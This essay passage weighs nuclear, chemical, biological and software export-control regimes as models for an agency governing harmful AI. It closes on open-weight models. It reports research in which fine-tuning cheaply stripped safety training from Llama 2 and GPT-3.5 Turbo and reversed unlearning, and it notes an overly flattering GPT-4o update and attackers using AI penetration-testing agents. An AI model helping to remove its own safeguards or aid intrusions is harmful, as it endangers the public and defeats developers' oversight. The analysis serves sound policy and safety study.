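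Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, as OPCW investigators established. The convention's members suspended Syria's rights under it in 2021, but Russia's vetoes in the Security Council blocked harsher measures.

**Iran.** An Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in 2002. Inspectors confirmed the breach, sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran accepted tight limits and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped complying. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants.

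Since then the audit has broken down. The last estimate of Iran's most highly enriched uranium was 440.9 kg, on 13 June 2025 (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). At an enrichment of about 60%, that stock contains some 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one such quantity within a month. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that four Western governments said in November 2026 that the agency had lost track of the stock for a year and a half, and that inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. The agency also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant,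 its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, but the bombing began that day.

In three of these five cases, the first decisive evidence came from a war, an exile group or defectors. Routine inspection made cheating harder and slower, and it gave other governments findings they could trust, but a determined state could still evade it. An AI agency should expect to depend heavily on informants too.

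Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, concludes that these bodies are better at verifying compliance than enforcing it, because enforcement depends on whether the great powers agree. Compliance also rises and falls over decades. He doesn't think this makes agreements on AI pointless, since they need to hold only until researchers learn how to build advanced systems safely. That is a reasonable defence of a treaty meant to give researchers that time, but it applies less well to a body that must keep dangerous tools from criminals indefinitely.

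### The argument by analogy

The case for copying these regimes usually stays implicit. Written out, it has five premises:

1. The danger depends on a scarce input that nobody can do without.
2. Outsiders can see the dangerous activity.
3. Only a few parties supply the input.
4. States agree on what to forbid.
5. Inspectors can separate peaceful use from harmful use.

If all five conditions hold, a body that controls the input and inspects its users can keep the dangerous technology from most of those who seek it. Nuclear weapons meet the conditions fairly well, though none perfectly.

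*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) is the fullest attempt to fit AI to this pattern. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium and keep them from "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) reject the comparison in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, and a cartel works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere.

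#### The scarce input

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that computing power is what a nonproliferation regime for AI could control. They cite a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its score on standard tests, and a relationship between the two that has held across fifteen orders of magnitude of computing power. Unlike data and algorithms, chips are physical objects that a government can count and track.

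Horowitz and Kahn reply that chips are only part of what makes a model good. Better algorithms get more from the same hardware, and knowledge of them spreads freely. The correlation shows that more computing power makes for better models, but not that a given level of ability will keep requiring the same amount. Even advocates of strict controls accept this point. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which calls for a way to halt large training runs worldwide, says that progress in algorithms would soon make any fixed limit on computing power obsolete. It proposes that an expert panel revise the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less computing power. The IAEA, by contrast, has used the same threshold of 8 kg of plutonium for decades, because the amount needed for a bomb depends on physics.

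Copying is a more serious difficulty. Controlling uranium limits the number of bombs because each bomb needs its own supply, but a model trained once can be copied thousands of times. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Sophia Hatz's 2025 review of 43 works that use the comparison, notes that even leading advocates of chip controls concede that the release of trained weights has no nuclear parallel. Running a downloaded model still takes some hardware, but far less than training it.

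Hendrycks and colleagues have a partial answer, because controlling chips is only the first of three measures in their plan. The second is to guard the weights of the most capable models against theft, and the third is to build safeguards into AI services, much as companies that make DNA to order screen requests for known pathogens. The plan is therefore stronger than its slogan about uranium suggests. But the second and third measures protect closed models, so most of the plan would do little against a group that works with open weights. The first premise therefore holds for making a frontier model but not for copying or converting one.

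#### What outsiders can see

Inspectors can detect nuclear work by its radiation, its distinctive buildings and the traces it leaves in dust. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts built a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement that any trained person could repeat. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent, because nobody can yet look inside a model and produce evidence of future harm that the whole field would accept.

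Dodge and Hochberg (2026) take the objection further in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that one model may draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote this part of the article, from their conversation with it. The example is sound, and it means that inspectors could not check models in use by counting anything.

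Inspectors could check the places where developers train AI models. A data centre big enough for a frontier model needs a lot of land and electricity, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect satellites to find undeclared ones easily. Hatz's review cites a researcher who studied how nuclear treaties are verified and concluded that the problems with AI might become manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. The review also notes that hidden chips are harder to find than hidden uranium because they are not radioactive. An observer could therefore learn that somebody is training a large model, and might with cooperation learn more, but would not detect a criminal who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a rented machine.

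#### The suppliers

The third premise fits AI best. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and Nvidia dominates the design of the chips. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, written during the June 2025 strikes on Iran, Brundage thinks this makes the supply of computing power much easier to monitor than the nuclear supply chain, because there is one TSMC and one ASML but there are nine nuclear powers. He adds that an "IAEA for AI" would not be enough, since Iran was being bombed even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings.

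Horowitz and Kahn call the concentration temporary. Smugglers already move restricted chips into China on a large scale, and Chinese firms have strong reasons to learn to make their own. Dodge and Hochberg oppose any treaty on AI but want the United States to exploit the bottleneck on its own while it lasts. They cite estimates that the bottleneck will lose half its strength in five to ten years.

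Smuggling is weaker evidence against export controls than it looks, because the Khan network smuggled too, and few people conclude that nuclear export controls were worthless. The two sides also have different targets in mind. Horowitz and Kahn doubt that anyone can stop a large state from catching up, and they are probably right, but Hendrycks and colleagues are trying to stop terrorists, who will never build a chip factory. Chinese firms' success would hurt that plan only if they sold to anyone who asked.

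Unlike chips, finished models have many suppliers. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, count 51 notable models that companies around the world built in 2023 and two that governments built. Horowitz and Kahn add that if open models slightly behind the best are good enough for most illicit purposes, there is no small group of companies left to control.

#### Agreement on what to forbid

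Even after Hiroshima, it took 23 years to reach the NPT. The first attempt, according to Hatz's review, was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as a scheme to preserve the American lead. A study in the review argues that the NPT became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

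AI has not caused a disaster comparable to Hiroshima, and the two leading AI powers are still competing for advantage. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to sign any agreement and cheat, so that only democracies would obey it. They cite German violations after 1919 and Soviet violations during the Cold War, and the history of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, supports their view. But they leave out the agreements that states largely kept, and their argument is about limits on the great powers themselves.

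Governments agree much more about private attackers. None wants terrorists to have a biological weapon, and the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540 to help prevent that. The European and British bans on AI made to generate child abuse images show that legislators can also agree on a narrow class of system. So the fourth premise holds for a short list of uses, but not for powerful AI in general.

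#### Peaceful and harmful use

Klyman and Piliero think the analogy fails at the last premise. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries that rely on this. A peaceful AI system does not operate in any special way that separates it from a harmful one.

Civilian and military uranium enrichment are not cleanly separated. The centrifuges that enrich uranium to the 3% to 5% used in a typical power reactor can also enrich it to the 90% used in weapons, and reaching 5% takes most of the separative work needed to reach 90%. The long dispute over Iran's nuclear programme was about this overlap. Still, an inspector can measure the enrichment level from a sample. No such measurement of a model's weights can show its purpose, and only a converted model comes with other evidence of it.

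#### What the critics offer instead

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons and AI differ in how they benefit their owners. A state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how others treat it. AI's value rises by degrees with its performance. They take this as a further reason to drop the nuclear model, and it does mean that an AI agency would have no natural threshold to enforce. But it also makes partial success worth more. A nuclear agency that let one bomb through would have failed badly, whereas an AI agency that kept criminals two years behind the frontier would have achieved something, provided that defenders used that time.

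The two sides are closer on that point than the titles of the opponents' papers suggest. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain time, and ask what governments would do with it. They would focus on standards and existing bodies, and give the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization as examples. This approach is sensible for honest developers but does little about criminals.

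Hatz's review defends the analogy on more modest grounds. It finds that researchers often use nuclear history to borrow concepts such as deterrence, to learn what not to do, and to make bold ideas respectable enough to discuss, none of which requires the two technologies to be alike. Even discovering that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful. These points are fair, and they explain why researchers keep using the comparison despite so much criticism. They are good reasons to study the IAEA, but they are not enough to justify building a copy of it for AI.

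### Why the biological regime is the closest match

The table compares AI with all three weapons regimes, not just the nuclear one, because the regimes meet the conditions so differently. It has two columns for AI because training a frontier model has so little in common with working with a released one.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Training a frontier model | Copying or altering a released model |
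|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Yes: plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Partly: some key ingredients | Hardly: a small sample of a pathogen can grow | Yes, for now: advanced chips in large numbers | No |
| Visible activity | Mostly | Large plants yes, small batches no | Rarely | The site is visible, its purpose is not | No |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No: thousands of plants | Some, for listed pathogens and made-to-order DNA | Yes | No: anyone with a copy |
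| Agreed ban | Yes, except for five states | Yes | Yes | No | Only for a few uses |
| Separable peaceful use | Mostly, by measurement | By purpose and quantity | Poorly | No | Only through evidence of how someone altered it |

A regime for training runs could borrow a good deal from the nuclear one. But an AI nonproliferation agency would mainly deal with the spread of harmful models among private groups, and for that biology is the better guide, mainly because pathogens can be grown and model files can be copied. A thief can grow more anthrax from a stolen vial but can't make more plutonium from a stolen gram, so inventories are much less useful for controlling pathogens and models than for controlling nuclear material. Knowledge and small facilities also matter more in both fields than rare materials do. Vaccine laboratories have much the same equipment as weapons laboratories, and companies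 that fine-tune models for hospitals have much the same computers as those that fine-tune them for fraud. Defenders in both fields also have to do some of the same things as attackers, such as growing a dangerous microbe to test a vaccine or attacking a network to find its weaknesses.

Klyman and Piliero also point to the Biological Weapons Convention as a possible model, along with the risk assessments that governments require for dangerous biological research. They suggest sorting laboratories into tiers of concern and separating the power to authorise them from the power to shut them down. The treaty is a discouraging example, since 50,000 people worked undetected on what it banned, but national rules are a better one. After someone posted anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists in 2001, Congress tightened the law so that laboratories holding any of several dozen listed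 pathogens and toxins must register, and the people who handle them must pass a background check. Many DNA suppliers also screen their customers and orders. An AI agency could apply similar measures to the developers of the most dangerous models and the companies that host them, and it could begin without a treaty.

The resemblance is limited, and most of the differences make AI harder to control. Only a few thousand people have any reason to handle anthrax, so registering them is practical, whereas hundreds of millions of people use general models. Germ weapons also require practical skill as well as knowledge, and that has probably stopped more attackers than the Convention has. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had money and trained scientists, sprayed anthrax over a district of Tokyo and harmed nobody, because it had grown a harmless vaccine strain. Using a model file takes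 much less skill, and a capable model can supply some of the skill its user lacks.

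## What happened when governments tried to control software

The weapons regimes deal with physical goods, but an agency for harmful AI would mostly have to control files. Governments have also tried to control software. Since the 1990s, they have treated encryption programs as munitions, put spyware on an export list, made it a crime to supply hacking tools, and asked the companies that sell such tools to vet their customers.

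### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. Until the end of 1996, American arms regulations listed strong encryption alongside tanks and missiles, and anyone exporting it needed a licence. The government had a real interest in controlling it, because its agencies gathered intelligence by reading foreign messages.

Officials usually licensed mass-market programs only if their keys were short, typically 40 bits, which allows 2<sup>40</sup>, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1995 a French researcher found a 40-bit key in eight days by trying values on his institute's idle computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would have taken him 2<sup>88</sup> times as long.

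In June 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann gave away PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), an email encryption program. The Senate was considering a resolution in favour of built-in "trap doors" for the government, and he wanted the program to spread before the law changed. It soon reached other countries. Exporting it without a licence was a felony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, though Zimmermann said that other people had put it on the internet. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a statement for a later lawsuit, he said that the Customs Service investigated him for three years and closed the case in January 1996 without an indictment. By then, he said, PGP was the worldwide standard for encrypting email.

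People also got round the rules by printing the code. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code, the text its programmers wrote, in a $55 book with a typeface that a scanner could read. Anyone abroad could scan the pages and compile the text into a working program. MIT Press had asked the State Department to confirm that the book was exempt, but had received no answer by the time of Zimmermann's statement. The department had told an engineer, Phil Karn, that a printed book of encryption code could leave the country but that a floppy disk with essentially the same code was a defence article. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned more than 6,000 pages of a later version of PGP and posted the result online.

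#### Code as speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, whose source code filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence, so he sued. During the case, President Clinton moved control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules exempted print but covered disks and the internet.

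In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled two to one for Bernstein. The majority reasoned that source code is a form of expression because people write it for other people to read, and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. Requiring an author to get a licence before publishing is a prior restraint, which American courts accept only with strict safeguards. The encryption rules had hardly any. Officials could refuse a licence whenever an export seemed inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once an application went to the President, and no court could review a refusal.

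The majority called its holding narrow. It gave no opinion on object code, the string of zeros and ones that a computer runs, and said that much software is surely not expressive. The dissenting judge thought most people wanted encryption code for what it did, so exporting it was more like supplying a tool than publishing an article. The court soon vacated the ruling (Politech mailing list, 2000).

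The other major ruling was the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley*, in April 2000. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his course website. All three judges agreed that the US constitution's free speech clause protects source code. They added that national security can outweigh that protection if the government shows that the harm is real and that its rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". They sent the case back to the lower court because the Commerce Department had by then amended the rules.

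Those amendments, issued in January 2000, ended most of the controls. Companies could export retail encryption with keys of any length after a single technical review, and anyone could post public source code if they told the government where it was. The lawsuits added pressure, but trade probably mattered more. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, so the controls were reducing American companies' sales without keeping the technology from anyone. Online shopping also needed strong encryption.

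The controls had some effect. Netscape and Microsoft shipped weakened software abroad for years, and most foreign customers used it. But anyone willing to download PGP could have strong encryption, which would have included the more careful terrorists and spies. The weakened software also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short "export" keys, and that an attacker could trick modern browsers into using them.

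The American litigation over gun-printing files went similarly. In 2013 the State Department ordered Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its plans for a plastic pistol, which users had downloaded about 100,000 times in a few days. The company argued that the files were speech. In 2016 an appeals court declined to suspend the restriction while the case continued, and since 2020 a Commerce Department rule has required a licence to post files that are ready for a 3D printer. The government has therefore kept legal power over these files, but copies of the pistol's plans have been online throughout.

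### Spyware on an export list

In December 2013 the 41 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added "intrusion software" to their common list of dual-use goods. Two European companies, FinFisher and Hacking Team, had sold spyware to governments that used it against dissidents.

The members defined intrusion software as software that is specially designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and that either takes or changes data or makes a program carry out instructions from outside. They controlled the products that create, deliver or operate it, and the "technology" for developing it, which in export law includes technical knowledge. They did not control the intrusion software itself, because the owner of an infected phone would have become an exporter by crossing a border.

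The reference to technology could also restrict legitimate security research. A researcher who finds a flaw often proves it by writing an exploit, a short program that uses the flaw to make the target run outside instructions. Exploits fit the definition closely, so detailed notes on how one works could count as controlled technology, even if the researcher was sending them to the company that had to fix the flaw. The US Commerce Department's draft version, proposed in May 2015, required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. An American who found a flaw in a German product might have had to wait for a permit before warning the manufacturer. So many security companies and researchers objected that the department withdrew the draft. That same year, Hewlett-Packard pulled out of sponsoring a hacking contest in Tokyo because of the legal uncertainty.

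In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to report vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. They also narrowed the product controls to products designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, and excluded ordinary update programs that run with the owner's permission. The United States' own rules took effect only in 2022, with an exception for most legitimate security work.

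The revised control has helped somewhat against companies with a known address. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016. FinFisher had already gone into insolvency when German prosecutors charged four of its former managers in 2023 with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But the best-known spyware, Pegasus, comes from NSO Group in Israel. Israel is not a member of the Arrangement, and its government approved the company's sales.

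### Making it a crime to supply hacking tools

Export law applies to a product regardless of its maker's intent, but the criminal law on hacking tools depends largely on intent. The Budapest Convention of 2001, a Council of Europe treaty on cybercrime with around 80 parties, covers these tools in Article 6. States that apply the article in full must punish people who make, sell, obtain or distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for hacking offences, if they intend someone to use it for one. The drafters chose "primarily" as a compromise. They thought "exclusively" would make the offence almost impossible to prove, while covering every program a hacker might use would criminalise honest suppliers. The article explicitly excludes tools for authorised testing or protection. Some governments were still wary, and the treaty lets them opt out of everything in the article except the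 ban on supplying stolen passwords and access codes.

Section 3A of Britain's Computer Misuse Act, in force since 2008, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a program intending it to be used for a hacking offence, or to obtain one in order to commit such an offence or pass it on for that purpose. Supplying a program is also a crime if the supplier only believes it is "likely" to be used in such an offence. The maximum sentence is two years.

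That last part worried security companies, because anyone who distributes a popular testing tool knows that some criminals will get it. To address this, guidance for prosecutors lists factors to consider, such as whether the tool sells through legitimate channels and has many lawful users. In Germany, where a similar law led some developers to take their tools offline, the Constitutional Court ruled in 2009 that the offence did not cover dual-use programs. This is a sensible result for defenders, but an explicit exemption would give suppliers more certainty than a rule that depends on prosecutors' restraint.

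The British offence works well when a tool's marketing makes its purpose clear. Goncalo Esteves ran a website where customers paid to check whether antivirus programs would detect their malware, and he sold software to help malware avoid detection. He pleaded guilty to section 3A offences and received a two-year sentence in 2018.

Governments have had much less effect on tools that both attackers and defenders use. The company that sells Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing network security, vets its buyers, but criminals used pirated copies for years. In June 2024, an operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency took down 593 of the internet addresses they were using. Le Monde Informatique's *Artex* (2026) describes the same problem with Artex, a framework in which AI agents carry out penetration tests. According to Microsoft, several state-linked groups and criminals now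 use it to survey networks, attack passwords and look for vulnerabilities. In some break-ins they gained privileged access within three hours of first targeting the victim. An intent test would catch those users, if the police could find them, but would leave the tool on the market.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with companies that sell spyware, software vulnerabilities and hacking for hire. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought such products.

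*The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (UK government, 2025) is voluntary and has 27 signatories. Governments that sign it commit to practices such as licensing exports only to a named user for a lawful purpose, and to exploring ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from public contracts. They should also define what counts as legitimate penetration testing and research, which suggests that the drafters had learned from the trouble over intrusion software.

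Guidelines for the industry followed on 11 November 2026. They call on companies to vet customers, build in technical barriers to misuse, and stop sales and support where serious misuse is a credible risk. They carry no penalties. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) reports that 14 of the 43 countries at the conference endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan. Campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory kill switches, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). One participant told Starks that there was no coherent way even to track what countries were doing at home.

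There is little sign so far that behaviour has changed. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026), by the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry alliance, found spyware companies or their technical infrastructure still present in seven signatory states. That is weak evidence of bad faith, because the code allows the trade and only tries to make it responsible. A more serious problem is that Israel and India, where important sellers are based, do not take part, and neither does Spain. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher whom Panagiotopoulos interviewed, thinks many governments are unlikely to accept an accountability mechanism because they regard these tools as necessary for their own security.

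The governments that endorsed the guidelines have some leverage over the sellers because they buy from the sellers and issue their export licences. An AI agency would have no such leverage over a criminal service, which sells to other criminals.

### Why some controls partly worked

All four efforts did best against sellers who were few and easy to find. In the 1990s, encryption rules shaped Netscape's products for years because the company had sales to lose, but they had almost no effect on PGP, which was free software. In the spyware trade, Messieh (2024), in *Mythical Beasts and where to find them*, mapped 435 entities in 42 countries, but only 49 were vendors, and most of the rest were investors, holding companies and individuals. Regulators could follow that many vendors, although the Atlantic Council's *Mythical Beasts* (2026) found that brokers and resellers hide much of the trade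 and that current policy largely misses them.

Intent tests and exemptions for defenders mainly reduced the harm that controls did to honest people. The encryption rules had no intent test, so they put a professor with a website under the same rules as an arms dealer. The Wassenaar members took four years to fix a definition that should have exempted vulnerability reports from the start. These provisions also help a control work, because security companies and researchers can supply much of the evidence against criminals but are unlikely to help enforce a law that threatens them.

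Whether export rules worked depended most on agreement among supplier countries. Encryption controls collapsed once buyers could get equivalent products elsewhere, and buyers can get around spyware controls in the same way as long as a major exporter hasn't joined them. But agreement would not have stopped PGP, because Zimmermann gave it away and needed no foreign sales office.

### How a model differs from an encryption program

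Brundage and colleagues based their 2018 warning on a comparison between AI and cryptography. That comparison has become less exact since then, and several of the differences make AI easier to control.

The clearest difference is cost. One programmer could write PGP, whereas training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The developers are therefore large organisations with offices, investors and lawyers, and a regulator can deal with them much as it dealt with Netscape. This advantage lasts only while they keep the weights private. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said in CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023), "All it takes is one person to leak the model". A company may also choose to publish a model that was expensive to make, as Meta and Alibaba have done.

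Hardware requirements make large AI models somewhat easier to control than PGP was. PGP ran on a 1991 home computer, while a 200-gigabyte model needs at least three specialised chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many users would rent those chips from a cloud company, which can check who they are. But smaller or compressed models need much less memory and can run on a good laptop.

The way people use closed models gives governments a bigger advantage. People needed a copy of an encryption program to use it, so providing encryption abroad meant exporting the file. The developer of a closed model sells only the model's answers and keeps the file, so the 2018 warning applies much more strongly to open-weight models.

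A file of weights may also have a weaker claim to be speech. American judges protected source code because people read it and use it to explain ideas, and nobody reads weights that way. Printing weights in a book to get around export controls would not work either, because 100 billion of them, at 500 to a page, would fill 200 million pages. But the Sixth Circuit held that code does not lose protection merely because it also performs a function, and researchers do publish weights to share their results. An American agency that wanted to license publication would be wise to give its officials narrow criteria and deadlines, and to let applicants appeal to a court. The Ninth Circuit found in 1999 that the export rules for encryption software lacked all three.

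AI models are harder for governments to control than encryption software because their abilities can be hidden. Zimmermann knew exactly what PGP did, and officials could classify an encryption product by the length of its keys. The developer of a general model may learn only after release that the model can break into networks or help design a toxin, and officials have no single number they can use to decide which models to control.

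## Why published models are hard to control and how much time restriction buys

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model after release can correct the model for every user at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company that is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for publishing models. If testers found a serious danger in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could stop offering it, but every existing copy would still work.

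### Why nobody can recall a released model

A group that gets a model file third-hand has exactly what the first person downloaded. Companies and volunteers keep copies on servers in many countries, and an order to delete one copy has no effect on the others. A car maker can recall a faulty car because it knows who bought one, but nobody keeps a list of who has a model. Hugging Face counts downloads, but that doesn't show how many people have the file, because one company's servers may fetch it hundreds of times and copies passed on by portable drive aren't counted.

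A downloaded model also runs without any connection to its developer, who can't repair it, see what people ask it or switch it off. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak substitute for this control. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose models were allegedly put to Chinese military uses that the licence explicitly forbade.

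Withdrawing a model still has some effect. Casper and colleagues accept that a model can become much less accessible once companies stop serving it, and people with only a casual interest may give up. A withdrawal would probably help most in the first days, before many people have copies. But a group planning an attack is more persistent than the average user, so an agency would have to make its important decisions before release.

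### How cheaply users can remove safeguards

Safety training mostly changes when a model uses what it has learned and leaves the knowledge in place, so undoing that training takes far less work than teaching the model something new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the largest version of Llama 2, a Meta model from 2023, with less than $200 of computing power. Another team undid safety training with only about a hundred examples.

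Most attackers would not have to repeat this work. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, often without standard tests detecting it.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* concludes instead from such experiments that limiting the publication of weights misses the real weakness, which is fine-tuning itself. In one experiment, researchers broke the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than $0.20. Closed models do share the weakness, and an agency that ignored fine-tuning services would leave an obvious gap. But the altered copy of a closed model stays on the developer's machines. The developer can inspect the customer's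 examples, test the result, close the account or withdraw the service. It can do none of this for a published model on someone else's computer.

Researchers have also tried to remove dangerous knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that unlearning has tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken some of the best methods. Casper and colleagues think a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning and data, so they judge a safeguard by how much work it takes to remove. By that measure, the most promising results come from changing the text a model learns from, much earlier in its development.

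### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models from scratch to test whether a model never trained on dangerous text would be harder to convert. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one model on the full collection and the others after filtering out biology documents that might help someone make a weapon.

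The filter first flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list, which included words such as "pathogen". About nine in ten documents passed this keyword search. The strictest version of the filter discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents for the last phase of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed for training.

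The filtered models did no better than chance on a test of weapons-related biology in which they could not compare the possible answers. On unrelated subjects they did as well as the unfiltered model. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 300 million tokens of text like that which they had removed. Users could undo earlier safeguards that developers had added after training within several hundred steps at most. Filtering lasted more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards that the researchers tested.

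O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. They expect the text to be harder to get than the computing time. The research materials they used are a fairly harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and even these cost their makers more than $200,000. A group that could write the real equivalent might already have most of the expertise it wanted from the model.

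Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well again. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented this. But no combination of safeguards survived an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds less. But an attacker may need more help applying a text than finding it.

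The experiments also used small models and multiple-choice questions about facts, so they don't show how a filtered frontier model would perform on a long practical project.

Later researchers have tried to make filtering stronger and less wasteful. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training text and also adjusted the model at intervals during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text. To bring a model with 1 billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text as after filtering alone. The unwanted text in this experiment was ordinary medical writing. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters single tokens instead of whole documents, because unwanted passages often occur in otherwise useful documents.

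Filtering works better in some cases than in others. Casper and colleagues cite an attempt on gpt-oss that had no useful effect. They think filtering works best for whole fields of science and engineering, and poorly for narrow topics or tendencies such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can separate offensive hacking from defensive security, since both require much the same skills.

#### Moonshot's attempt

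Some evidence on hacking comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model with about 3 trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in October 2026. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company had traced the model's growing hacking ability to security material in its general training text and security exercises in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both and kept ordinary programming tasks. It then asked the model to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

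A version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released model solved 81% and its predecessor, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the material therefore undid about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot itself reports that an open model from its competitor DeepSeek, V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7%, so an attacker could get much of the lost ability elsewhere.

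This was a weaker intervention than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about security was already in the weights. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot released it, before any attacker had fine-tuned it. Even so, the company deserves credit for publishing a comparison with and without the cuts, and an agency could reasonably ask every developer of a powerful open model to do the same. The effect was small, and it would probably be small for hacking ability in general, since a model that is very good at finding mistakes in code will also find the dangerous ones.

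### What restrictions on open models would cost

Because safeguards on published models don't last, an agency's only stronger option is to stop or delay publication. That would have real drawbacks, and the case for open models is stronger than it seems when the debate is about terrorists.

Research is one of the clearest benefits of open models, because anyone can study their inner workings, whereas the developer of a closed model decides who may do so. Casper and colleagues mention DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose release allowed independent safety researchers to examine a system close to the frontier. Research on safeguards also depends on open models. O'Brien and colleagues used one to draw up the keyword list for their filter, and they published their own models so that others could test them.

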